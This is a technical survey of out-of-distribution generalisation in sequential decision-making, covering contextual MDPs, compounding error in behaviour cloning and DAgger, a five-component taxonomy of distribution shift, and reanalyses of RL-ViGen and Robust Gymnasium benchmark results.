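# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned sequential decision-making: defining distribution shift and testing for it

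## Policies, environments and what it means to generalise

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a learned system to keep performing well under conditions that differ from those that produced its training data. In sequential decision-making, the learned system is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The agent applies this rule repeatedly. For example, a robot arm, a game-playing program and flight-booking software all act, observe the result and act again. Researchers study how well a policy performs when its surroundings, its task or its own earlier actions lead to situations absent from training. Most of their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

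### A robot that fetches a mug

Suppose a robot has to bring a mug from somewhere in a room to a table. The *state* of the room at each moment includes the robot's position, the angles of its joints, the mug's location and whether the gripper holds the mug. The robot receives only an *observation* of that state, such as a camera image and its joint angles, which can leave out details such as the location of a mug hidden behind a box. The robot then takes an *action*, a motor command, and the room enters a new state. The *transition function* $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The next state is uncertain because the same grip on a wet handle sometimes holds and sometimes slips. Each action also earns a *reward*, a number that here is 1 when the mug reaches the table and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt,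 from the starting position to success or a time limit.

The *return* adds up the rewards. In its usual form, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set out along with the other basic definitions, later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mug that arrives on the 50th step is worth about 0.61 at the start of the episode, and one that arrives on the 200th step about 0.14, so a policy that takes longer scores lower.

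The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in a state. If the robot has only observations, the policy uses those instead, and it may use all of them since the episode began. A robot with memory can then go back to a mug it saw before the box blocked the view. States, actions, rewards, the transition function and a distribution over starting states form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent has observations instead of full states, the process is a *partially observable* MDP.

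Policies can be learned in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things out, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher return. Imitation learning starts from an expert's demonstrations, and its simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each pair of situation and expert action as a supervised training example. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past behaviour, good or bad, with the rewards recorded and no further trials. An offline policy can fail even in an unchanged room because, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, it may choose actions that the dataset hardly covers. If every logged run went left around the sofa but the policy's estimates favour going right, the log contains no data to correct those estimates.

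### One task in many versions

A robot that can fetch one mug in one room is not much use. To talk about a whole family of rooms, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the *contextual* Markov decision process. A *context* is a seed or a set of parameters that fixes one version of the environment: the friction of the floor, the weight and colour of the mug, the layout of the furniture. The environment draws a context at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Formally the process is a tuple

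$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)\big)$$

in which $C$ is the set of contexts and $p(c)$ the distribution over them. $S'$ is the set of underlying states (where things are, leaving the context aside) and $p(s' \mid c)$ the distribution of starting states in a given context. $A$ and $O$ are the actions and observations, $R$ the reward function, $T$ the transition function, and $\phi$ the function that turns an underlying state and a context into an observation. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$, and the definition adds one restriction: $T$ gives probability zero to any step that changes $c$. Apart from the set of actions, which stays the same throughout, everything about the environment may depend on the context.

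The agent may or may not observe the context. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compares agents that receive the context directly with agents that have to infer it from how their body responds, using contexts such as the length of a pendulum or the torso mass of a four-legged robot. In other benchmarks, such as the arcade-style game suite Procgen, the context is only a number that seeds a level generator. Under Procgen's standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. Chance events within an episode, such as a handle slipping once, are not part of the context, unlike a slippery floor. Kirk and colleagues leave these events in the transition function because, they argue, nobody controls them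 outside a simulator.

Training and testing then differ in the contexts they use. The designer of a test picks a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$, both subsets of $C$, and produces a policy from a limited amount of experience in the training contexts alone. The objective is the policy's expected return over the test contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}(c)}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big]$$

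Here $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the environment with its context fixed at $c$, $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that environment, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the original distribution $p(c)$ restricted to $C_{\text{test}}$ and rescaled to sum to one.

In *zero-shot* evaluation, the policy is not trained on the test contexts and receives no data from them beforehand. It may still use what it observes within the episode. For example, a robot whose policy has memory can tighten its grip halfway through lifting a mug that turns out to be heavy, and the test remains zero-shot. However, the robot does not get a second try. Ndir and colleagues contrast this with the few-shot setting, in which a legged robot could explore a new terrain, adjust its gait and repeat the task.

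Papers differ on whether the training and test sets may overlap. Ndir and colleagues hold that they must be disjoint for a real test of generalisation. Kirk and colleagues' definition has no such condition, and Procgen's test distribution includes the 200 training levels. Overlap matters a good deal in a kitchen with four mugs, three of them seen in training, but hardly at all when a generator makes a vast number of levels.

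The definition also changed what "generalise" means. In older work on reinforcement learning, it meant coping with unfamiliar states within a single MDP, such as a corner of the room the robot had not yet entered. In the contextual setting, it means coping with unfamiliar environments. Kirk and colleagues state that this is a class of problems rather than a single problem. One can easily construct families of environments in which the training contexts carry no information about the test contexts, and there no learner can do well without outside knowledge. A claim that a policy "generalises" therefore means little without a description of the training contexts, the test contexts and how the two are related (for instance, whether the test values lie inside the training range, recombine training values or go beyond the range).

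### Why acting in sequence differs from classifying

Most of statistical learning assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Sequential decision-making breaks this assumption because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. A robot that turns too early may end up facing a wall, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph still receives the same next photograph.

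*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard account of how a cloned policy's mistakes accumulate. Each policy has its own *visitation distribution*, which describes how often it reaches each state. Behaviour cloning fits the learner to the states the expert visits, but the learner then acts in the states it visits itself. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. The chance of a first mistake during the episode is at most $T\epsilon$. That mistake may take the learner to a state absent from the demonstrations, and in the worst case it acts wrongly for the rest of the episode, which is at most $T$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of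 one in a thousand, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes per episode, whereas this bound allows 10. In some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the episode length.

The effect of a policy's mistakes depends heavily on whether they are recoverable. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Then, over $T$ steps, a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ *on the states it reaches itself* has a total loss at most $uT\epsilon$ above the expert's. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, aims to train such a policy. It runs the current policy, collects the expert's action for every state the policy reached, adds these examples to the dataset and retrains the policy.

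Later theoretical results were better for systems that choose from a finite set of actions but worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reviews results for discrete actions in which error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task and, in some cases, with the right training loss, does not grow at all. For continuous actions such as motor torques, it proves that error can grow exponentially. The theorem covers learners that have only demonstrations and do not know the dynamics. It holds even when the system is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Roughly, the argument is that a learner may have too little data to tell which of two systems it faces, when each system's expert behaves in a way that would destabilise the other system. Doing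 nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate the expert will destabilise one of the two systems.

That is a deliberately constructed worst case. According to the paper, policies can avoid the bound if they commit to a short sequence of actions at a time ("action chunking") or use a richer kind of randomness. Plain behaviour cloning can also avoid it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same result and studies two of these remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the problem.

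A policy can leave its training distribution through its own errors, even in a room where nothing has changed. When the room does change, the effects of the change mix with the effects of those errors. A slightly slicker floor may put the robot two centimetres off at the third step, and by the sixtieth step the robot is somewhere it has never been. The final return is low in either case, so testers cannot tell from it whether the policy was unable to handle the floor or whether one early slip led the robot into unfamiliar states.

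Fetching a mug also differs from most classification tasks in having more than one right answer. The robot can go left or right around the sofa, and an expert's demonstrations may contain both routes. A learner that minimises squared error on them will average the two and drive into the sofa. Simchowitz and colleagues note that roboticists usually give this averaging problem as their reason for using policies that can represent several distinct strategies. Having several right answers also affects testing, because agreement with a reference action is a poor measure of success when a different action would have worked just as well.

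### Testing in the training environment

Supervised learning researchers have long tested models on held-out data, but reinforcement learning researchers mostly scored agents in the same environment used for training, a practice that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as customary. The most popular benchmarks were Atari video games and robot-like bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. When the training and test contexts are the same, the generalisation gap (average return on training contexts minus average return on test contexts) is zero by construction, whatever the agent has learned.

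An agent that scores well in the environment it was trained in may have learned very little. Brute, a search method that ignores the screen and looks for a good fixed sequence of button presses, at one time beat the best learning algorithm on 45 of 55 Atari games. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) recounts this result and describes experiments in which agents were trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested on others. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every condition, but their test rewards differed enormously, and those trained on only 10 mazes did badly throughout. The usual precaution at the time was to add some randomness to the evaluation, for example by making the agent occasionally repeat its previous action, but this did not reliably expose the overfitting in these experiments.

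How much an agent memorises depends on the task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated arm learned to throw a ball into a box at unseen positions after training on as few as five random seeds. With five boxes in the scene and the agent told which one was the target, it still overfitted after training on 100 seeds. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that choosing algorithms by training return leads to the wrong choice if the aim is generalisation.

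In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on standard Atari games and tested them on altered versions, most of them easier, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. The deep-learning agent that held up best lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, while human players improved on 13 of them. The agents had trained with randomly repeated actions, but this noise had not prepared them for a change in the game itself.

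### Two meanings of "systematic"

Researchers in this field use the word "systematic" in two largely unrelated senses. One describes the environment. Zhao and colleagues separate noise, such as a gust of wind or sensor jitter, from variation in the parameters of the underlying process, such as a heavier object, a different camera or a worn motor. This second kind of variation can produce "systematic shifts" between training and deployment. A systematic shift in this sense is a lasting change in the process that generates experience, and one that somebody could specify. For example, a worn motor might consistently deliver 80% of the commanded force.

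The other sense describes the learner and is called *systematicity*. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in their critique of neural-network models of the mind, argued that anyone able to think one thought can also think others with related content. Similarly, a robot that understands "put the mug on the tray" should understand "put the tray on the mug", however odd the request. Kirk and colleagues adopt a definition from language research, in which systematicity is generalisation by recombining known parts and rules. Their example is an agent that has learned the basics of stacking blocks and can then build new arrangements. Systematicity comes in degrees, and the agent in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) carried out instructions it had not seen in training, but the paper denies that it shows "complete systematicity".

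A worn motor is a systematic shift, but skill at recombination will not compensate for it. Both senses of "systematic" apply when a designer leaves a particular pairing out of training. If the robot has fetched blue mugs and red bowls but never a blue bowl, testing it on blue bowls introduces a systematic shift in the environment, and success is some evidence of systematicity in the robot's policy.

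## Which part of the interaction has changed

Suppose the mug-fetching robot succeeds on 90% of attempts in the laboratory but 40% in a customer's kitchen. The kitchen floor may be slicker, or the mugs may start on a higher shelf. Somebody may have mounted the camera at a different angle or compressed the policy to fit a cheaper chip. The policy may also have drifted into states its demonstrations never covered, which could have happened in the laboratory too. Researchers have used "distribution shift" for all of these, although they need different repairs. For example, re-aiming the camera would not fix a problem caused by a slick floor.

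Wibowo and colleagues' June 2026 taxonomy reserves the term "distribution shift" for cases in which some part of the interaction has changed how it works. Researchers in imitation learning and offline learning mostly use the term for a gap between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy visits. The two definitions differ on ordinary cases, such as a cloned policy that fails in an unchanged room.

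### Five places where a change can enter

The taxonomy starts from a single step of interaction with five variables: the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. By the chain rule of probability, their joint distribution is a product in which each variable depends on the ones before it. Two assumptions shorten that product. The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The observation therefore drops out of the last two factors:

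$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Behind each factor stands a *generating function*, the mechanism that produces that variable. Wibowo and colleagues compare the situations before and after a change while holding the learned parameters of the policy fixed. A distribution shift is then any difference between the two joint distributions, and such a difference requires at least one generating function to have changed. That leaves five possible sources:

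- The *initial-state distribution* $p(s_0)$ changes if mugs start on a shelf instead of the counter. The factor $p(s)$ is a source of its own only at the reset that begins an episode. From the second step on, the state is whatever the dynamics and the robot's earlier actions produced.
- The *observation mechanism* $p(o \mid s)$ changes if the same room produces a different image, for example because somebody knocked the camera or replaced it with a coarser one.
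- The *policy implementation* $p(a \mid s,o)$ changes if the learned parameters stay the same but the device computes actions from them differently. Rounding the numbers to fewer digits (quantisation), pruning the network or moving it to other hardware can all do this.
- The *transition dynamics* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ change if the same motor command in the same state leads somewhere else, as on a slick floor.
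- The *reward mechanism* $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ changes if the customer starts deducting points for spilled coffee.

Learning also changes the probabilities in the policy factor, $p(a \mid s,o)$, so Wibowo and colleagues write it as $\pi_{\theta,\mathcal{I}}(a \mid s,o)$, where $\theta$ is the learned parameters and $\mathcal{I}$ is the conditions of implementation. Only a change in $\mathcal{I}$ counts as a shift.

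In a zero-shot test, changing the reward has a different effect from changing any of the other four factors. A frozen policy that does not receive rewards as input acts exactly as before, and only its score changes. A new reward rule alters behaviour only if the agent is still learning from it or the policy's memory includes past rewards.

An environment can change over time without a distribution shift. In one of the paper's examples, obstacles advance by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The states and observations change, but the agent trained with this rule, so the dynamics are the same as in training. If the designer instead makes the obstacles move at random or by two cells, the dynamics have changed.

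### Between training and testing, or during operation

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes by when they occur. If a robot trains on dry floors and is then tested on a wet one, they call this *OOD generalisation* (OOD is short for out-of-distribution). If someone waxes the floor while the robot is working and still learning, they call it *non-stationarity*. Both can happen in one study, as when researchers train a policy in simulation to control a pendulum, update the simulator between training rounds with data from the real device, and finally test on the real device without further learning. The training distribution changes over time, and the test distribution differs from it.

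Memory alone does not change which category a test belongs to. An agent with frozen parameters may work out the new task from what it has just observed, but the change still lies between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues' contextual process suits this kind of change better than a change during an episode. It holds the context fixed for a whole episode, so if somebody waxes the floor halfway through, the transition function has to include that change.

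Wibowo and colleagues studied changes during learning in a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent sees a small window around itself and must reach a goal among ten obstacles. They trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes, then changed one component and continued training for another 150. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.96 to 0.80 and PPO's from 0.73 to 0.46. When the agent's window shifted by one cell along both axes, DQN's rate fell from 0.96 to 0.44, while PPO's went from 0.73 to 0.76.

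PPO was still improving at episode 250 and did better without any change, so its small rise does not show that the slipped window helped. A before-and-after comparison during learning therefore needs a parallel run in which nothing changes. Each condition had only five runs, and several of the differences between algorithms were small relative to the variation across runs. The paper also condenses the drop and recovery into a single shift adaptation score. Still, the reversal between DQN and PPO on moving obstacles and on the slipped window is large enough to make a general claim of "robustness" look doubtful, at least in this small world.

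### A mirrored camera

In all these experiments, somebody knew which component had changed. An agent that has only its observations may not be able to tell that anything has changed. Wibowo and colleagues show this with a room that has two starting positions. Before the change, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and the camera image is accurate. Afterwards, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera produces a mirror image.

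| True position | What the image shows | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.7 | 0 |
| right | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | 0.7 |
| left | right | 0 | 0.3 |

The agent sees "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the change. Before the change, it sees "left" in episodes that start on the left, and afterwards in episodes that start on the right. Two generating functions have changed, but their effects cancel out in the distribution of observations, so someone who monitors only the images will not detect the change. The joint distributions of position and image do not overlap, however, because no combination that was possible before the change is possible after it.

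The change can't be detected until the agent moves. When it drives right, the image slides the wrong way, which gives a policy with memory evidence that something has changed. Now suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that somebody also wires the motors backwards and moves the rewarded spot to the opposite side of an otherwise symmetrical room. Everything the agent sees and earns then has the same probabilities as before. Four components have changed, but no policy can detect it, and every policy's expected return is the same. The number of changed components is therefore a poor guide to how hard a test is. That number also depends on how the tester chose to describe the state.

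### Mismatch in the states a policy visits

The older usage compares visitation distributions. In the discounted form that Wang, Hon and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift*, use, the visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The distribution depends on the starting states, the dynamics and the policy, so $d^{\pi}$ changes with the policy even when the environment stays the same.

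Both usages appear in that one paper. Wang and colleagues describe the central difficulty of offline reinforcement learning as distributional shift between the learned policy and the policy that produced the data, which can make the learner overestimate the value of actions it has hardly any data on. In the problem they study, they have plenty of data from a source environment but little from a target environment with different gravity, joint kinematics or body shape. They hold the reward and the starting distribution fixed and let only the transition function differ, so this is a dynamics shift in the five-part taxonomy. The offline learning difficulty is not a shift in that taxonomy, because no generating function has changed.

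### How the errors of a clone compound

The argument that visited states matter rests largely on a quadratic bound from Ross and colleagues. For a policy cloned from an expert, with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, the bound over $T$ steps is $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, it allows 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if errors do not compound.

The $\epsilon$ in this bound is an average over the steps of the episode, so the expected number of mistakes also depends on when the errors occur. It reaches the full 10 only if all of the error is in the first step, where the clone takes a wrong turn with probability 0.1 and then gets every later step wrong. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the episode and the clone never recovers, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.9. This still grows quadratically with the length of the episode,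 but with roughly half the constant.

The better bound, $uT\epsilon$, comes from letting the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, then increasing $t$ from 0 to $T$ one step at a time. Each increase gives the learner one more decision, in a state it reached itself. If it disagrees with the expert there, the damage is at most $u$, because the expert takes over right afterwards. The total damage over the $T$ increases is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. If the expert can limit the damage from any mistake to 5, the term is 0.5. If a mistake ruins the remaining 100 steps, the term is 10 again, which is no improvement.

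DAgger is designed to achieve a low error rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits. In each round, the expert labels the states that the current policy has reached. The designer may let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor, provided that the expert's share shrinks towards zero. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy in the sequence does nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy could have done on all the collected data. This guarantee is useful only if some policy in the class can fit the expert on all the collected states.

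Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space, with a human driver as the expert. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from the edge. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and so the data contained no example of standing next to one. DAgger's benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter feeds into the next prediction. It got 85.5% of characters correct, against 83.6% for ordinary supervised training.

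### What changed in the account of horizon

For more than a decade, this analysis supported the view that the total error of behaviour cloning grows quadratically with the length of the task, while that of interactive methods such as DAgger grows linearly if mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap came from how earlier work trained and analysed the cloned policy.

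Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert, and let $R$ be the largest possible total reward in an episode of $T$ steps. The usual argument is that cloning reaches a per-step error of about $\log|\Pi|/n$, and that the loss in return is at most about $RT$ times that error. If the reward can be up to 1 at every step, $R = T$ and this bound grows with $T^2$.

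Foster and colleagues left the outline of cloning alone but used the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each expert action. Language models train on the same loss. Minimising it amounts to fitting the probability of whole trajectories, so their analysis works with whole trajectories as well. Let $\rho$ be the probability that two policies disagree *anywhere* in an episode. The probability that they never disagree is

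$$1-\rho = \sum_{\tau} p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories $\tau$. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi'$ leaves the expression unchanged, so it makes no difference which of the two is driving. Until the first disagreement, they are on the same path anyway. The step from the expert's states to the learner's states, which is where the older analysis lost a factor of $T$, costs nothing here. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in return is at most

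$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound depends on the length of the task only through $R$. With a reward at every step, a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under the older bound.

The quadratic bound remains correct because it uses only the average error per step, so it must allow for the worst case, in which each error occurs in a different episode. Suppose instead that the 0.001 comes from one expert episode in a thousand, in which the clone would be wrong at all 100 steps. The average error per step is still 0.001, but $\rho$ is also 0.001, so the loss is at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. A per-step error rate is a weak summary of how well a clone will do, since the same rate is compatible with both 0.1 and 10.

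The new result depends on several conditions. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can help. Growth can also be quadratic if the expert chooses randomly among several actions, although a low-variance expert avoids this. Finally, the set $\Pi$ must contain the expert. It probably did not in the kart game, where a linear controller was trained to imitate a human from 25-by-19-pixel images, so DAgger's advantage there does not contradict the theorem. Where the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that, with a reward at every step, no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a loss better than one proportional to $T/n$ on every problem.

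Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari shooting game, longer episodes did not make the clone any worse when total reward was rescaled to make episodes of different lengths comparable. The walker has continuous actions, for which Simchowitz and colleagues proved that error can grow exponentially. These findings are compatible because the proof concerns a constructed worst case, while the walker is one benchmark that turned out to be benign. Exact agreement is also not a useful measure for motor torques, since two policies will almost never output the same number. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that interaction with an expert sometimes helps, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

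### A shift, or an effect of learning

When a clone drives off the edge of an unchanged track, Ross and colleagues would say that it meets a different distribution of states from the one it trained on, which violates the assumptions of supervised learning. Wibowo and colleagues would reply that the track, camera, kart and scoring are the same as before, and that the only difference is between two policies, which are supposed to change through learning. They classify this difference as a consequence of learning and leave its proper treatment to future work.

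The two descriptions fit together if one separates the contributions. Let $d_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of states in the training data, $d^{\pi}_{\text{train}}$ the distribution that the finished policy visits in the training environment, and $d^{\pi}_{\text{test}}$ the one it visits in the test environment. Then

$$d^{\pi}_{\text{test}} - d_{\text{data}} = \big(d^{\pi}_{\text{test}} - d^{\pi}_{\text{train}}\big) + \big(d^{\pi}_{\text{train}} - d_{\text{data}}\big)$$

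In the first bracket the policy is the same but the environment differs, while in the second the environment is the same but the policy differs from whatever produced the data. Wibowo and colleagues use "distribution shift" for the kind of change in the first bracket, and papers on imitation learning usually use it for the kind in the second.

The process-based definition is clearly better for designing tests, because a tester can write down "friction reduced by half" and apply it to ten different policies. A mismatch in visited states can't be reused this way, because it differs between policies and changes with retraining. But visited states can be measured. If a deployed robot begins to fail for unknown reasons, engineers may see from its logs that it is in unfamiliar states long before they work out which component changed. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not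 solve this diagnostic problem. The visitation view also explains why DAgger works, which a list of environmental changes cannot do.

It seems sensible to keep "distribution shift" for a change in the decision process and "visitation mismatch" for a difference between the states in the training data and those the policy visits. Testing should then start with the finished policy in its unchanged training environment. If the policy already fails there, visitation mismatch is a likely cause. However, the effects of shift and mismatch on the return do not simply add up. A policy that stays near the edge of its training data may cope on a dry floor but fail on a slightly damp one, where a more thoroughly trained policy would perform almost as well as before.

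### Hard colours and hard cameras

The strongest evidence for separating the components is that the ranking of methods depends on which component changes. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on camera images in one fixed scene and tested them zero-shot in scenes with different colours, lighting, camera positions or robot bodies. One of its environments, Adroit, simulates a five-fingered hand that opens a door, swings a hammer and reorients a pen. Wibowo and colleagues regrouped the results by component. The entries below are success rates in per cent, pooled over the three tasks.

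| Method | Training reference | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 | 37 | 61 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 | 23 | 42 | 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 61 | 23 |

PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. SGQN learns which pixels matter for the decision and trains the agent to rely on them. Their scores are within three points of each other under the easy changes. Under hard colour changes, PIE-G scores 60 and SGQN scores 32, but under hard camera changes, PIE-G scores 16 and SGQN scores 51. Testing only colour changes would therefore lead to the wrong choice of method for a robot whose camera might get knocked.

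VRL3 has the highest score in training and fails completely when the colours change, yet it scores 61 with an easy change of camera. Yuan and colleagues attribute the partial success on cameras to a common training trick, shifting each image by a few pixels at random, which resembles a small camera movement. They explain SGQN's result by suggesting that attending to the important pixels gives the agent a better grasp of the geometry of objects, which is plausible but untested. SGQN did poorly in first-person navigation and driving, where the agent's own body is not in the picture.

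The percentage losses that Wibowo and colleagues calculate from these scores are less reliable than the scores. By their figures, PIE-G loses 30% under hard colours and 81% under hard camera changes. They measure each loss against a training score, which they read off the published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged over the last tenth of training. A proper baseline would run each finished policy in the original scene under the same protocol as the shifted tests. The weakness is visible in one driving result, where a method appears to score 8% better in changed weather than in training. The comparisons of 60 with 32 and of 16 with 51 do not depend on these training scores, because they use only the benchmark's test scores.

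The benchmark's designers also chose what counts as "hard" separately for each kind of change, so a hard camera position and a hard set of colours may differ in severity. In the table, PIE-G beats SGQN on these colours and loses to it on these cameras, but this does not show that camera changes are generally more harmful than colour changes. Yuan and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, and Wibowo and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

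### Noise in the sensors and noise in the motors

The second reanalysis concerns HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward. The data come from *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that can disturb an agent's observations, its actions and its environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues trained PPO without disturbance, then added zero-mean Gaussian noise at every step of the test. Without noise, the return was 5751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut the return by 84%, to 901, while the same noise on the actions cut it by 34%, to 3790. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the return was 616 with noisy observations and 3072 with noisy actions.

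A noise standard deviation of 0.10 does not mean the same thing for observations as it does for motor commands, so the comparison does not show that PPO is more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors. Observations include joint angles and velocities, which have different units and ranges from motor commands, and the same standard deviation may swamp one signal and barely disturb another. Wibowo and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as one of equal severity. A fair comparison first needs a common scale, such as the amount of noise that reduces a reference controller's return by a tenth.

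Each draw of the noise is random, but its presence is a lasting and specifiable change in the process, so this is a systematic shift in the sense that applies to environments. There is no shift if the noise is also present in training. Gu and colleagues trained agents with and without noise, and returns fell more steeply for those trained without it. Only the version without noise in training tests generalisation to a new condition, since the other measures how well an agent can learn and act in a noisy world.

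Policies trained with noisy rewards scored 6812 and 6351 in a noise-free test, above the baseline policy's 5751. Because these are different policies tested without noise, the comparison is evidence about the effect of adding noise to training, but not about how a fixed policy responds to a shift.

### Where the background colour belongs

Wibowo and colleagues classify a new background colour on Adroit as a change of initial state. Under their convention, anything in the scene that is fixed at reset belongs to the state, anything that changes during an episode belongs to the dynamics, and only the camera's own parameters belong to the observation mechanism. Yuan and colleagues, who built the test, appear instead to treat the new colour as a change only in what the agent observes, which they contrast with changes of robot body or road layout.

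A new background colour can legitimately be described as a change in either the initial-state distribution $p(s_0)$ or the observation distribution $p(o \mid s)$, depending on how the modeller defines the state. Let $x$ be the position of the hand and the objects, and $b$ the background colour. If the state is $(x, b)$, then $p(s_0)$ has changed, because the new colour had never occurred at reset, while the camera still maps states to images as before. If the state is $x$ alone, the hand and objects start where they always did, but the same state now produces a different image, so $p(o \mid s)$ has changed. The pixels, the policy's actions and the success rate are identical under both descriptions.

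Sometimes there is a technical reason to prefer one description over the other. If the colour varies between episodes but stays constant within each, the images in an episode share something that $x$ does not determine. Including the colour in the state captures this, whereas treating it as fresh observation noise at each step does not. If training uses a single colour and the test uses a single new one, both descriptions work equally well.

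The choice of convention affects conclusions about the field. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published studies by component and found none that tested the observation mechanism. But one of those studies changes background colours, and another changes lighting and textures, among other things. Under the other convention, both would count at least partly as tests of the observation mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues note that their selection is illustrative and that the convention affects the result. Classifying a moving video behind the hand as a change in dynamics is even more likely to mislead. PIE-G keeps a success rate of 56 under the hard video condition, and a reader who takes this to mean "robust to changed dynamics" might expect it to handle a heavier hammer, which the video test did not examine.

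Noise on the actions raises the same problem. Gu and colleagues treat it as a disturbance of the action, separate from the environment. Wibowo and colleagues assign it to the dynamics, because $a$ stands for the command before the noise is added. But elsewhere they describe the policy-implementation component as the source of the *executed* action, which would place the noise there instead. A motor that jitters and a chip that rounds its outputs can have the same effect on the robot's arm. Whichever of the five labels is used, an engineer deciding which part to replace needs the physical description, "noise added to the motor command after the policy has chosen it".

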